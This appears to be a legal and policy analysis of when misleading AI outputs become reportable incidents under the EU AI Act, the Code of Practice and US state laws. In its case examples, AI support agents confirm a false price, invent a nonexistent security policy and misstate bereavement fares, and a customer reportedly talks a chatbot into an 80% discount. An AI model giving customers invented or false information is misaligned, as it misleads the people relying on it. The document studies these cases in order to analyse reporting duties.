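# When a misleading AI output counts as a reportable incident

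## What turns a false AI answer into an incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. Chatbots and similar systems give false answers every day, but only some of those answers harm anyone, and fewer still fall under a law that requires someone to notify an authority. In a small case from 2026, Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, sent a customer an email with a typing error. It said the price would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24, when the company meant 48. The customer queried the increase, and the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong figure.

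*Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company then shut the agent down and sent a correction. The mistake caused hardly any harm. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* describes no lasting damage, and since the company had meant to deliver 48 rolls, the worst likely result was a subscription cancelled over a price rise that did not exist. On those facts, the harm was not serious enough for an authority to need to know. It is harder to say whose output it was, because the mistake began in the company's own email, the agent repeated it, and neither account names the firm that trained the underlying model.

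### The terms

A false output is an AI answer that states something untrue. It is usually called a "hallucination", which suggests invention, but the toilet-paper agent only repeated a false statement that its own company had made. The support bot of the coding tool Cursor did invent its answer. CXM recounts that in April 2025 the bot told users that running the software on more than one device broke a security policy, though no such policy existed. Customers have no easy way to tell either kind of false answer from a correct one. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* points out that an invented policy carries the same authority as a real one when it arrives through a company's own support channel.

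A misleading output is an answer likely to make a reasonable reader believe something untrue, whether through a false statement, an omission or misplaced confidence. From late 2022 to August 2025, a chat widget on the website JustAnswer invited Australians to join "for only AU$2" but left out the subscription of $45 to $75 a month that came with joining. The ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, announced that the company is to pay A$10 million in penalties. Whether or not AI wrote the widget's messages, a test that looked only for false sentences could have missed the omission.

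A false or misleading output becomes an incident when harm follows, even if the harm is modest. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, treat financial loss as harm to property, so a chatbot's wrong answer that causes a customer to lose a refund arguably counts as an incident. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as "hazards" rather than incidents, whereas Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count them as incidents.

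Wei and Heim also separate a flaw from an incident. A support agent that cannot look up current prices has a flaw from the day it goes live, but the near miss or harm comes later, when a customer asks about a price and relies on the answer.

A threshold is the level of harm, scale or probability above which an event becomes reportable. Materiality is whether an error matters enough to change the decision of the person or body relying on it. A price that is wrong by one cent is immaterial to nearly everyone, but a wrong refund deadline can determine whether a customer claims a refund. Attribution means assigning an output and its consequences to one of the parties that contributed to it.

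Materiality depends heavily on whose decision counts, so an error can be material to the person it misleads but not to investors in the company that runs the chatbot. Under US securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so harm to outsiders enters a company's filings only when it threatens the company's finances. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before the event nor in its next filing, even though the matching was generous. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

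### Who sees what

Attribution is difficult because several firms usually help produce one answer. A developer trains a general-purpose model, which can perform many kinds of task. A provider uses that model to build a system, such as a customer-service agent, and markets it under its own name. A deployer offers the system to its customers or uses it in its own work. A user asks a question and acts on the answer.

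The labels differ between texts. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, which defines the law's terms, uses "provider" both for the firm that develops a model and for the firm that builds a system on it. Its definition of "deployer" excludes anyone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the toilet-paper customer was only a user. A firm can also be both provider and deployer, as when a shop builds its own agent on a rented model and runs it under its own name.

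The developer trains the model and knows a good deal about how it tends to fail, but very little about the price lists, refund rules or hospital protocols that other firms will later ask it to explain. The provider writes the system's instructions, chooses how it draws on documents and databases, and decides when it must pass a conversation to a human. The deployer supplies the documents, which it may not keep current, and may be able to read the conversations.

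Wrong prices usually arise in that middle stretch. A language model has no access to today's prices unless someone connects it to a live database, as a University of Sydney article (2026) explains about pricing errors by the AI agent of Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain. If the connection is weak, the agent quotes old prices. The developer is unlikely to notice, because the error shows only when somebody compares the answer with the shop's own price list.

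Users choose what to ask and what to do with the answer, and sometimes they shape the answer too. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer who reportedly spent an hour talking a small UK business's chatbot into an 80% discount, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the business cancelled. The story comes from a social media post. If it is accurate, the model produced the discount code and the business had put the chatbot on its site, but the customer's persuasion was the main cause of the discount. Perset and Aranda's definition covers deliberate misuse, so such an event could still count as an incident, though the user's part in it would affect who should pay.

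Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that "no single actor in the chain has a complete picture" of how the system works. Firms keep some risks confidential for commercial reasons and are unaware of others they have created. Still other risks arise only when components from different firms interact, so inspecting a single component would not reveal them. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility on the regulated firm that uses the AI and give firms further up the chain a share based on what they knew and could prevent. That seems right for false outputs, though it assumes someone can reconstruct what each firm knew.

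Much of what passes between the firms is paperwork. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes how this works for a hiring system under the AI Act. The model's developer publishes a summary and gives documentation to the system's provider, the provider gives instructions for use to the personnel department, and the department tells applicants what part the AI played. Each firm depends on the one before it, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the same dependence among firms that build agents on other companies' models. These documents all pass from the developer towards the applicant, but news of a false output has to go back up the chain from an applicant or customer, who may not know that the answer was wrong.

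Automated monitoring fills only part of the gap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that deployers may be unable to adequately monitor what users feed into a model. It also cites a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. A fluent false answer is probably harder for a monitor to detect than a service failure, so the share reported by people may well be higher for misleading outputs.

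### Error, incident, reportable incident, liability

Discussions of AI failures often confuse four things: errors, incidents, reportable incidents and liability. An error is a wrong answer, whether or not it causes harm. An incident requires harm. An incident is reportable only if a law requires a named party to notify an authority within a set time. Liability means that the law holds a party responsible and requires it to pay compensation or a penalty, or otherwise put matters right.

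These are separate categories rather than steps leading up to liability. A company can be liable without having anything to report, and it may have to report an incident even when it has done nothing wrong.

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after the airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, as McMillan's *A Word of Caution* summarises. The airline did not have to report the error as an AI incident, because Canada had only proposed a reporting duty. According to Wei and Heim, China and the EU were still the only jurisdictions with such a mandate for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Even a duty modelled on the EU's would not have covered the case, since a lost fare refund falls well short of serious harm to property.

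For the reverse case, suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency, which the EU AI Act classes as a high-risk use. A faulty monitor from another manufacturer gives the system a wrong reading, the system ranks a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. The system's provider built and tested it properly, and liability might fall entirely on the maker of the monitor. The provider would still have to report the death, because the Act defines a serious incident to include a death to which the system leads "directly or indirectly", regardless of fault. This duty has yet to take effect. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, after an amendment in 2026 the high-risk rules apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products.

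Data breaches have made this separation familiar. In November 2026, Who Gives A Crap emailed its customers again, to say that someone had accessed their personal information without authorisation at one of its marketing software suppliers. Hollingworth (2026) quotes the email in *Aussie recycled toilet paper brand Who Gives a Crap discloses data breach*. The failure was in the supplier's systems, but customers needed to know about it whoever was to blame.

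Lawmakers have a practical reason to keep reporting separate from blame, since people who expect a fine tend not to volunteer a report. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and found that systems rarely serve both safety learning and accountability, because the two aims require conflicting designs. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) nevertheless lists both early detection of risks and accountability among the purposes of the reporting duty for high-risk systems. The most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, and the Commission has made clear that a report about one of them is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That will probably not reassure companies' lawyers much, since a claimant can still use a report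 to work out where to look for evidence.

### Why thresholds exist

If every false output were reportable, authorities would receive more reports than they could read, and serious cases would be mixed in with trivial ones such as wrong opening hours. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a wider duty to report burdens both the firms that file reports and the officials who receive them, especially where a person must review each one.

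A high threshold can also miss small losses that add up to a large one. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 10,000 customers that they cannot claim a $30 refund, and all of them give up. Each loss is too small to report, but the same fault has caused $300,000 in losses overall. An authority that assesses complaints one at a time will miss that total. Perset and Aranda account for this by defining an incident as an event "or series of events" and noting that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

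*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested ten real or adapted incidents against its own escalation criteria, which drew on existing rules. Sudden and severe events, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, met the threshold easily. Harms made up of many minor ones met it only because the criteria grouped events with a shared cause. Reporting laws do not always group events this way. The study shows how they can miss such harms, but not how often they do, because it covered only ten cases, chosen and graded by the people who wrote the criteria.

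Gomez and colleagues found the same weakness in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models. One of its thresholds is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below both figures. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for technology failures in finance, which use several lower limits, such as 100,000 affected clients, and require firms to add together incidents with the same root cause.

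The people affected by a false answer can be added up only if someone has the numbers. In the refund example, the deployer could count the affected customers if it kept and searched its conversations. But if a fault in the model led fifty shops to misinform 200 people each, no shop would see more than its own 200, and the developer might not know that any of the answers were false. In that case, nobody would know that a threshold of 10,000 affected people had been reached.

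Several kinds of evidence help show where the line between a false answer and an incident falls in practice, but each has gaps. Legal texts set out who must report what, but not whether anyone does. Court rulings show who pays, but only in disputes that get that far, and people seldom sue over sums as small as $30. Incident databases cover more cases, but they rely on news coverage and public submissions; the companies involved reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues examined. Audits and experiments can measure how often answers are wrong and how often people believe them, under conditions the researchers chose. Company documents describe how firms grade their own errors, when firms publish them. Proposed reporting criteria are the hardest to judge on paper and are best tested on a case whose facts are known.

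## The EU duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system in the EU to report any serious incident the system causes. The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, in the country where the incident happened. A false output is reportable only if the system counts as high-risk, the output amounts to an incident or malfunction, and the output caused or probably caused one of four harms. The deadline depends on the type of harm and on when the provider became aware of it.

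The Act leaves most of these terms vague and gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to publish guidance on them. The Commission published a draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. When it proposed changes to the Act later in November, it still listed the guidance as under preparation, and no final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. The draft is therefore the best evidence of how regulators will read the duty, but it is not binding, and parts of it are unfinished, including a sentence on when providers should contact the bodies that certify products, which stops at a colon.

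### Which systems are high-risk

Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes two kinds of high-risk system. The first is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that needs third-party assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act. The second is a system that its provider intends for a purpose in Annex III, such as employment decisions, credit scoring or insurance pricing. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

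That exception applies a materiality test before any error has happened. A tool that only converts CVs to a common format would probably be exempt, even if it later omitted a line and an applicant did not get the job as a result.

For high-risk classification, the provider's intended purpose matters more than what people do with the system. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the Commission's draft classification guidelines a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the uses listed there. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the draft dates from May 2026 and has no timetable for adoption. The guidelines would not be binding even in final form.

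Most customer chatbots and search summaries therefore fall outside Article 73, however serious the harm. Suppose a search engine's AI summary gives the wrong dose of a common painkiller and a reader dies after taking it. Death is the gravest harm the Act lists, but a general search engine has no Annex III purpose, so its provider would not have to report the death under Article 73. A separate duty for developers of the most capable models might still apply.

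The boundary is less clear for products with a built-in assistant. A 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, and its recitals exclude functions that only assist the user. The definition still covers components whose failure or malfunction endangers health and safety. A gas boiler's built-in assistant that explains error codes looks like user assistance, but a false instruction from it could endanger a household. Its classification would depend on whether bad advice counts as such a malfunction.

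When another provider modifies a high-risk system or integrates it into its own system, the original firm no longer counts as the provider, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The original firm must still cooperate and share documentation and known limitations. The duty to report would move to the new provider, which may know much less about why the model gives false answers.

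### What counts as an incident or malfunction

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to one of the four harms, but the Act does not define "incident" on its own. The European Commission describes a malfunction as any failure to function as intended or to reach the performance that the provider stated in its technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. It adds that incidents and malfunctions should not be strictly distinguished.

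Most false outputs would pass this test. One doubtful case is an error that the provider predicted. Suppose a provider documents that its CV-screening system misreads 3% of qualifications, and the system then misreads one. It has performed as documented, but nobody intended it to misread that CV, and the Commission lists misclassifications without excepting expected ones. If expected errors were exempt, providers could escape the duty by publishing a high enough error rate.

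Misleading outputs that contain no false statement are harder to classify. A summary of a patient's record might be accurate in every sentence but leave out an allergy. The system malfunctioned if the provider intended the summary to be complete, so the classification may depend on how the provider described the product.

Near misses do not qualify, because the definition requires an incident that "leads to" harm. If a nurse notices the missing allergy in time, the provider has no duty to report the error under Article 73, even though the system has the same fault as it would if the patient had been harmed, and the next nurse may not notice the omission.

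### The four harms

The first harm is the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health. The European Commission sets a fairly low threshold for serious harm to health. A condition qualifies if it requires a hospital stay, temporarily impairs a bodily function, or needs medical treatment to prevent such an impairment. Psychological illness qualifies if it keeps a person from significant activities, including day-to-day functioning.

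Disruption of critical infrastructure is reportable only if it is both serious and irreversible. A power cut that ends the next morning would not normally qualify. Most of the Commission's signs of irreversibility concern physical destruction, such as the loss of a satellite or a substation that would take years to replace. The sign most relevant to false outputs is the loss or corruption of essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, that nobody can reliably restore. An AI system that filled a registry with false entries could meet that description if no clean copy survived.

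The Act also covers serious harm to property or the environment. For property, the Commission asks whether the damage leaves it unfit for its intended use. The cost of repair or the loss in value "should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price", but neither is decisive. For a lift that cost €80,000, damage of less than €4,000 would be too small to count. Damage of €5,000 would exceed the minimum but might not be serious, since the lift might still run. The Commission lists other factors, including cultural significance, permanence and the effect on people's livelihoods.

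This scheme is hard to apply to purely financial loss. Suppose an AI system that assesses benefit claims wrongly finds a claimant ineligible, and she loses €6,000 over a year. Her money has no purchase price, and nothing needs repair. A lawyer could still argue that she suffered serious harm to property, because the draft mentions livelihoods and a footnote makes monetary value part of the general assessment of seriousness. But none of the Commission's examples covers a loss of money alone, so a provider could reasonably argue that it doesn't have to report the incident.

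The list of harms does not include damage to reputation. If a hiring system invents a criminal conviction for an applicant, the closest listed harm is an infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". The invented conviction could well breach such an obligation, because data-protection law requires personal data to be accurate.

Under Article 3(49), harm to health, property or the environment must be "serious" and disruption of infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible", but the article does not use the word "serious" for infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission nevertheless considers that only infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale" should be reportable, because otherwise authorities would receive reports that call for no action. It gives three examples: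 a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region or addresses in certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular backgrounds.

Authorities need some filter, but scale alone is a poor one. Suppose a facial-recognition system wrongly matches one man to a suspect and the police hold him for a week. The error seriously interferes with his liberty, yet on the Commission's reading it would not be reportable unless the system made such errors often. The OECD definition, which the draft reproduces in a footnote, requires a "serious" violation of human rights but not a large number of victims. The Commission could have used that test and treated scale as one sign of seriousness. Since the legislature left out even the word "serious", a court might reject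 the large-scale requirement.

The draft also gives no number for "large scale". A provider that learns of one wrong rejection has to guess whether there are enough others to meet that threshold, and it may need to search its customers' records to find out.

Errors that affect all groups equally may still be reportable. Suppose a credit-scoring system confuses people who share a name and wrongly refuses loans to 5,000 of them, spread evenly across sexes and ethnic groups. There is a good argument that this case is reportable, because the scale is large and the refusals rest on inaccurate personal data. However, the Commission's three examples all point towards discrimination, and a provider that looked only for unequal treatment would miss the case.

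### How closely the output must be tied to the harm

Under Article 73, a provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the serious incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The European Commission explains causation with a but-for test, under which a malfunction caused the harm if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without the malfunction.

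The draft does not require certainty, but it is unclear how much probability is enough. It refers both to harm that was "reasonably likely" not to have occurred and to harm that was "more probable" not to have occurred. Suppose an AI system misses a tumour that earlier treatment would have cured in 40% of patients. A 40% chance is arguably a reasonable likelihood, but it is less than even. Article 73 itself requires only reasonable likelihood, so the lower standard seems right.

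The link can also be indirect, which matters a great deal for false outputs. A false sentence rarely injures anyone until somebody believes it. If every human decision broke the chain of causation, hardly any false answer would be reportable. The Commission's examples of indirect harm all involve a person or organisation that acts on the output:

- An AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, and the physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient.
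- A system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor overlooks a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot.
- A credit-scoring system wrongly marks a person as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan.
- A recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who passed.

The loan example shows how a wrong score can cause a refusal, but not that the refusal is reportable. A refused loan does not injure anyone's health or damage property, so the only plausible harm is to fundamental rights, and a single refusal seems to fail the large-scale test. A lender's software supplier that read only the passage on causation would probably report too much.

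The Commission also excludes incidents caused by some human mistakes. An incident is reportable only if the system was being used for its intended purpose or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way, and if the incident did not result from wrong, unexpected use or "unexpected errors by the system-users". The duty covers a case in which a radiologist accepts a false all-clear from the system. If the system correctly marks a tumour and the radiologist misreads the mark, the provider probably has nothing to report, because the error is the radiologist's.

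Many real cases would fall between those two. Suppose the instructions require a second doctor to check every scan, an understaffed hospital skips the check, and a false all-clear harms a patient. The hospital used the system wrongly, but a provider that sells to busy hospitals can hardly call this unexpected. The exclusion applies only to unexpected misuse, so it narrows as evidence accumulates that professionals trust AI output too readily.

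The provider makes the initial judgement, and it has an interest in blaming the user. A safer rule would require the provider to file a report whenever the output was false and somebody relied on it, and to note any suspected user error. The authority could then decide how much the user's error mattered.

### When the clock starts

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing that the AI system caused it, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. It also sets a final deadline, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

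| What happened | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days after awareness |
| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |

After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship between the AI system and the death. For any serious incident, the provider may send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. This is useful when the incident involves a false output, because the provider may need weeks to reconstruct what output a user received and whether the user relied on it. The European Commission recommends an initial report when it is still unclear whether a disruption is irreversible.

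A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms, or is "likely" to harm, people's collective interests across several member states. A hiring system that rejected women in three countries might qualify. Article 73(3) lists a widespread infringement as an alternative to a serious disruption of infrastructure, so a literal reading could have made some near misses reportable without any actual harm. The Commission rules this out by requiring a widespread infringement to be a serious incident as well.

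The time limits depend on awareness of the serious incident. A provider may know that its system gives false answers without knowing that one of them harmed someone. For example, a job applicant rejected because the system invented a gap in her employment history usually sees only the rejection. The employer, as the deployer, is better placed to discover the error. Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer must take over the provider's duties.

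This arrangement leaves little time when the limit is two days. Article 73 counts from the awareness of the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer", so the provider's two days could start when the deployer becomes aware. A deployer that used its full 24 hours would then leave the provider one day. The Commission does not settle the point, because its summary of the deadlines mentions only the provider's awareness, while its passage on infrastructure also mentions the deployer's.

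The deployer also has to recognise a serious incident before it must report one. A personnel department would need to know that the answer was false, that it caused the rejection and that enough other applicants were rejected for the same reason. Few departments could establish all that from their own records. The provider could combine reports from many employers, but the duty in Article 26(5) does not require employers to report individual errors that fall short of a serious incident.

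After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes unless it informs the authorities first. The European Commission lists software updates, changed settings, overwritten training data and modified logs among the changes to consider. The rule affects the most natural response to a false answer from a language model, which is to rewrite the system's instructions and check whether the answer improves. If the provider doesn't keep the old version, it might destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

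The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that these may include a recall, a withdrawal from the market or a ban on making the product available. The firm also warns that failing to report carries significant liability risks. A provider that is unsure whether an incident is reportable therefore has reasons both to report it and to delay.

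### Sectors with their own reporting laws

Two exceptions remove a large share of harms from the reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act. Under paragraph 9, providers of Annex III systems need to report only infringements of fundamental rights if other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties on them. Paragraph 10 applies the same limit to AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of medical devices. In both cases, other laws govern the reporting of the remaining harms.

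The exception for medical devices limits how far the Commission's own examples apply. Software that analyses scans for a diagnosis is normally itself a medical device. If it misleads a physician and the patient is injured, the provider would report the injury under device law, and Article 73 would require a report only if the error also infringed fundamental rights. If software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is also a medical device, the same rules would apply to a death that follows from a wrong ranking.

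For finance, the European Commission points to DORA, the EU's law on technology failures at financial firms, so a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system would report under the AI Act only if the system infringed fundamental rights. One example in the draft is a model that uses postcodes and so keeps rejecting applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. Another is an insurer's tool that infers genetic predispositions from people's pharmacy purchases and raises their premiums. The insurer's inferences might all be true, but this part of the duty covers unlawful treatment whether or not the output was false.

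Operators in sectors such as water, gas and electricity already report serious disruptions under two other EU directives. In its draft guidance, the Commission concludes that for AI systems in those sectors, Article 73 of the AI Act covers only violations of fundamental rights, such as a program that repeatedly cuts power to low-income areas. If that is right, the two-day deadline for infrastructure incidents would apply to few cases. But elsewhere in the draft, the Commission explains when a disruption already reported under one of those directives should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act.

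The conclusion also goes further than the law. Paragraph 9 applies to *providers* that are subject to equivalent reporting duties. A water company may be subject to them while the software firm that sold it an AI system is not. Under the Act's wording, that firm should still have to report a serious and irreversible disruption. The Commission appears to exempt the whole sector, so the regulator would depend on the water company to work out that a false output caused the failure. The same question arises when an independent firm supplies credit scores to banks.

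Article 73 does not cover some products, including cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws. A 2025 Commission draft listed machinery, lifts and toys as subject to the reporting duty, but the EU moved machinery into the excluded group in 2026. The Commission must add equivalent rules, including rules on incident reports, to the machinery law by August 2028.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

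The change for machinery was part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU signed it on 8 July 2026 and published it in the Official Journal on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. It also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

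The amendment also changed who receives some reports. Under a new Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models, instead of a national authority in two cases. The first is when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on. The second is when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first case excludes Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

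Reports of the same false output can therefore go to different authorities. If a company trains a model and sells a CV-screening system built on it, the company reports to the AI Office. A competitor that builds an identical product on another company's model reports to the authority of the country where the incident happened. National authorities must pass every serious incident on to the Commission, so it should receive both reports and have some chance of noticing that one model is causing errors in several products.

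Deployers mostly stay under national supervision. An employer that discovers a serious incident would notify its national authority, and the system's provider would notify the AI Office. The AI Office must then promptly forward the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a hiring system from an Irish provider harmed applicants in Portugal, the AI Office would send that information to Ireland under the new paragraph, which does not mention the country where the harm occurred.

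The AI Office now supervises AI systems inside the largest search engines, but the duty to report serious incidents still covers only high-risk systems, so it would not apply to a search summary that gave the wrong painkiller dose.

### Whether anything is reportable today

The amendment postponed three sections of Chapter III of the Act, which cover classification, the technical requirements, and the main obligations of providers and deployers. Article 73 is in a different chapter and is not in the new timetable, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply to it. In September 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, still gave that date for Article 73.

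Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* goes further and lists the reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for systems covered by the product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as AI safety components in lifts. It describes this as earlier than originally planned. The original Act had delayed the duties for those products until August 2027, and the new wording delays only the three sections of Chapter III. On this reading, the amendment would have brought the reporting duty forward by a year, although it was meant to give companies more time. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lends this some support, since it interprets the postponement as limited to Chapter III. However, it highlights transparency as the remaining obligation and does not discuss incident reports.

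On the other reading, Article 73 is in force but will not apply to any system until December 2027 at the earliest. It covers high-risk AI systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Article 26(5) is also postponed, so deployers do not yet have to tell providers about serious incidents. Article 6 could still serve as a definition before its own obligations begin, but then providers would have a duty to report while deployers, who are most likely to discover the harm, would have no matching duty.

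A stronger argument comes from Article 111(2), which Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 rewrote. For high-risk systems placed on the market before the date on which Chapter III applies, the Act covers the companies responsible only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date onwards. December 2027 is still in the future, so every system in use today was placed on the market before then, and none can have changed since. The wording leaves some doubt about which date is meant, because some other parts of Chapter III started to apply earlier. But according to the recital on this rule, its purpose is to give providers time before the relevant provisions apply, which supports using the new dates.

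The recital on machinery supports the same conclusion. It lists Article 73 among the requirements that the machinery law must reflect and states the aim of having the new machinery rules start at the same time as the high-risk rules, in August 2028. The legislature would have had little reason to align these dates if it thought incident reporting for comparable products had begun two years earlier.

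Article 73 probably does not oblige anyone to report a false output today. A provider that learned of a death this winter would still be wise to report it, because no court has ruled on the question and failing to report would be hard to defend if the duty did apply.

Even after December 2027, Article 111(2) keeps a hiring system that came onto the market before then outside the Act's high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. Under the recitals, this also applies to new copies of the same system sold later. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance date, 2 August 2030. For a product built on a language model, much will depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change. If it does, most such products will probably come under the duty within a year or two, because providers replace models often. Otherwise, two employers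 could use similar systems that make the same false statement about an applicant, and only the newer system's provider would have to report it.

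## Reporting duties for developers of the most capable models

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, regardless of the purpose of the product built on the model. If the search summary in the earlier painkiller example runs on such a model, the model's developer may have to report the reader's death, even though Article 73 requires no report. California and New York have also passed reporting laws for model developers, but those laws exclude almost every false answer a member of the public could receive.

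### What the EU requires

The duty covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on them. As quoted by act legal, the Act requires developers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

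Article 55 does not set deadlines in days or list what a report must contain, but Commitment 9 in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does. Developers sign the Code voluntarily, and signing is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act. A developer that does not sign still has the duty to report and must show compliance in some other way.

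Signatories commit to tracking information before anything goes wrong, because records are often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer hears of an incident. Lost records are a particular problem with false outputs. A model can answer the same question differently the next day, so without a stored conversation it may be impossible to prove what the user read. Signatories keep the information they gather for at least five years.

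The initial report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The developer can later add a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs behind them, and any related pattern from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. A near miss is not reportable on its own, but the AI Office may learn of it through a report on a related incident.

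The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Latest date for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

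A reasonable suspicion of a causal link between the model and the harm is enough to require a report. The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be long after it hears of the harm. For example, if a developer reads about a poisoning in a newspaper, the period doesn't start until it learns that the victim had consulted its model.

The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. Resolving it means repairing the harm where possible, and assessing and reducing any related systemic risk. The developer can cover similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the first incident.

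On 4 November 2025, the European Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models. Its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting. act legal would have expected a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

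The Code also includes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which signatories "recognise". This assurance is in a recital to a voluntary document, so it probably would not stop a court from drawing its own conclusions. Confidentiality may protect developers more in practice, since the AI Office handles what they send under the Act's secrecy rules.

### A false answer under the EU duty

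The painkiller death fits the Code's wording easily. One death is enough and the link can be indirect, so it doesn't matter that the reader decided to take the dose. The developer would have ten days to report the death after learning that its model had written the summary.

A cautious developer would report the death. Article 55 refers to "serious incidents" without limiting them to those that reveal a systemic risk, and the Code includes a tendency to "hallucinate" among the possible sources of systemic risk. This literal reading seems stronger, though a developer could object that signatories are asked to interpret the Code in light of its aim of managing systemic risk, and that the error is hardly specific to the most advanced capabilities because much weaker models also give wrong doses.

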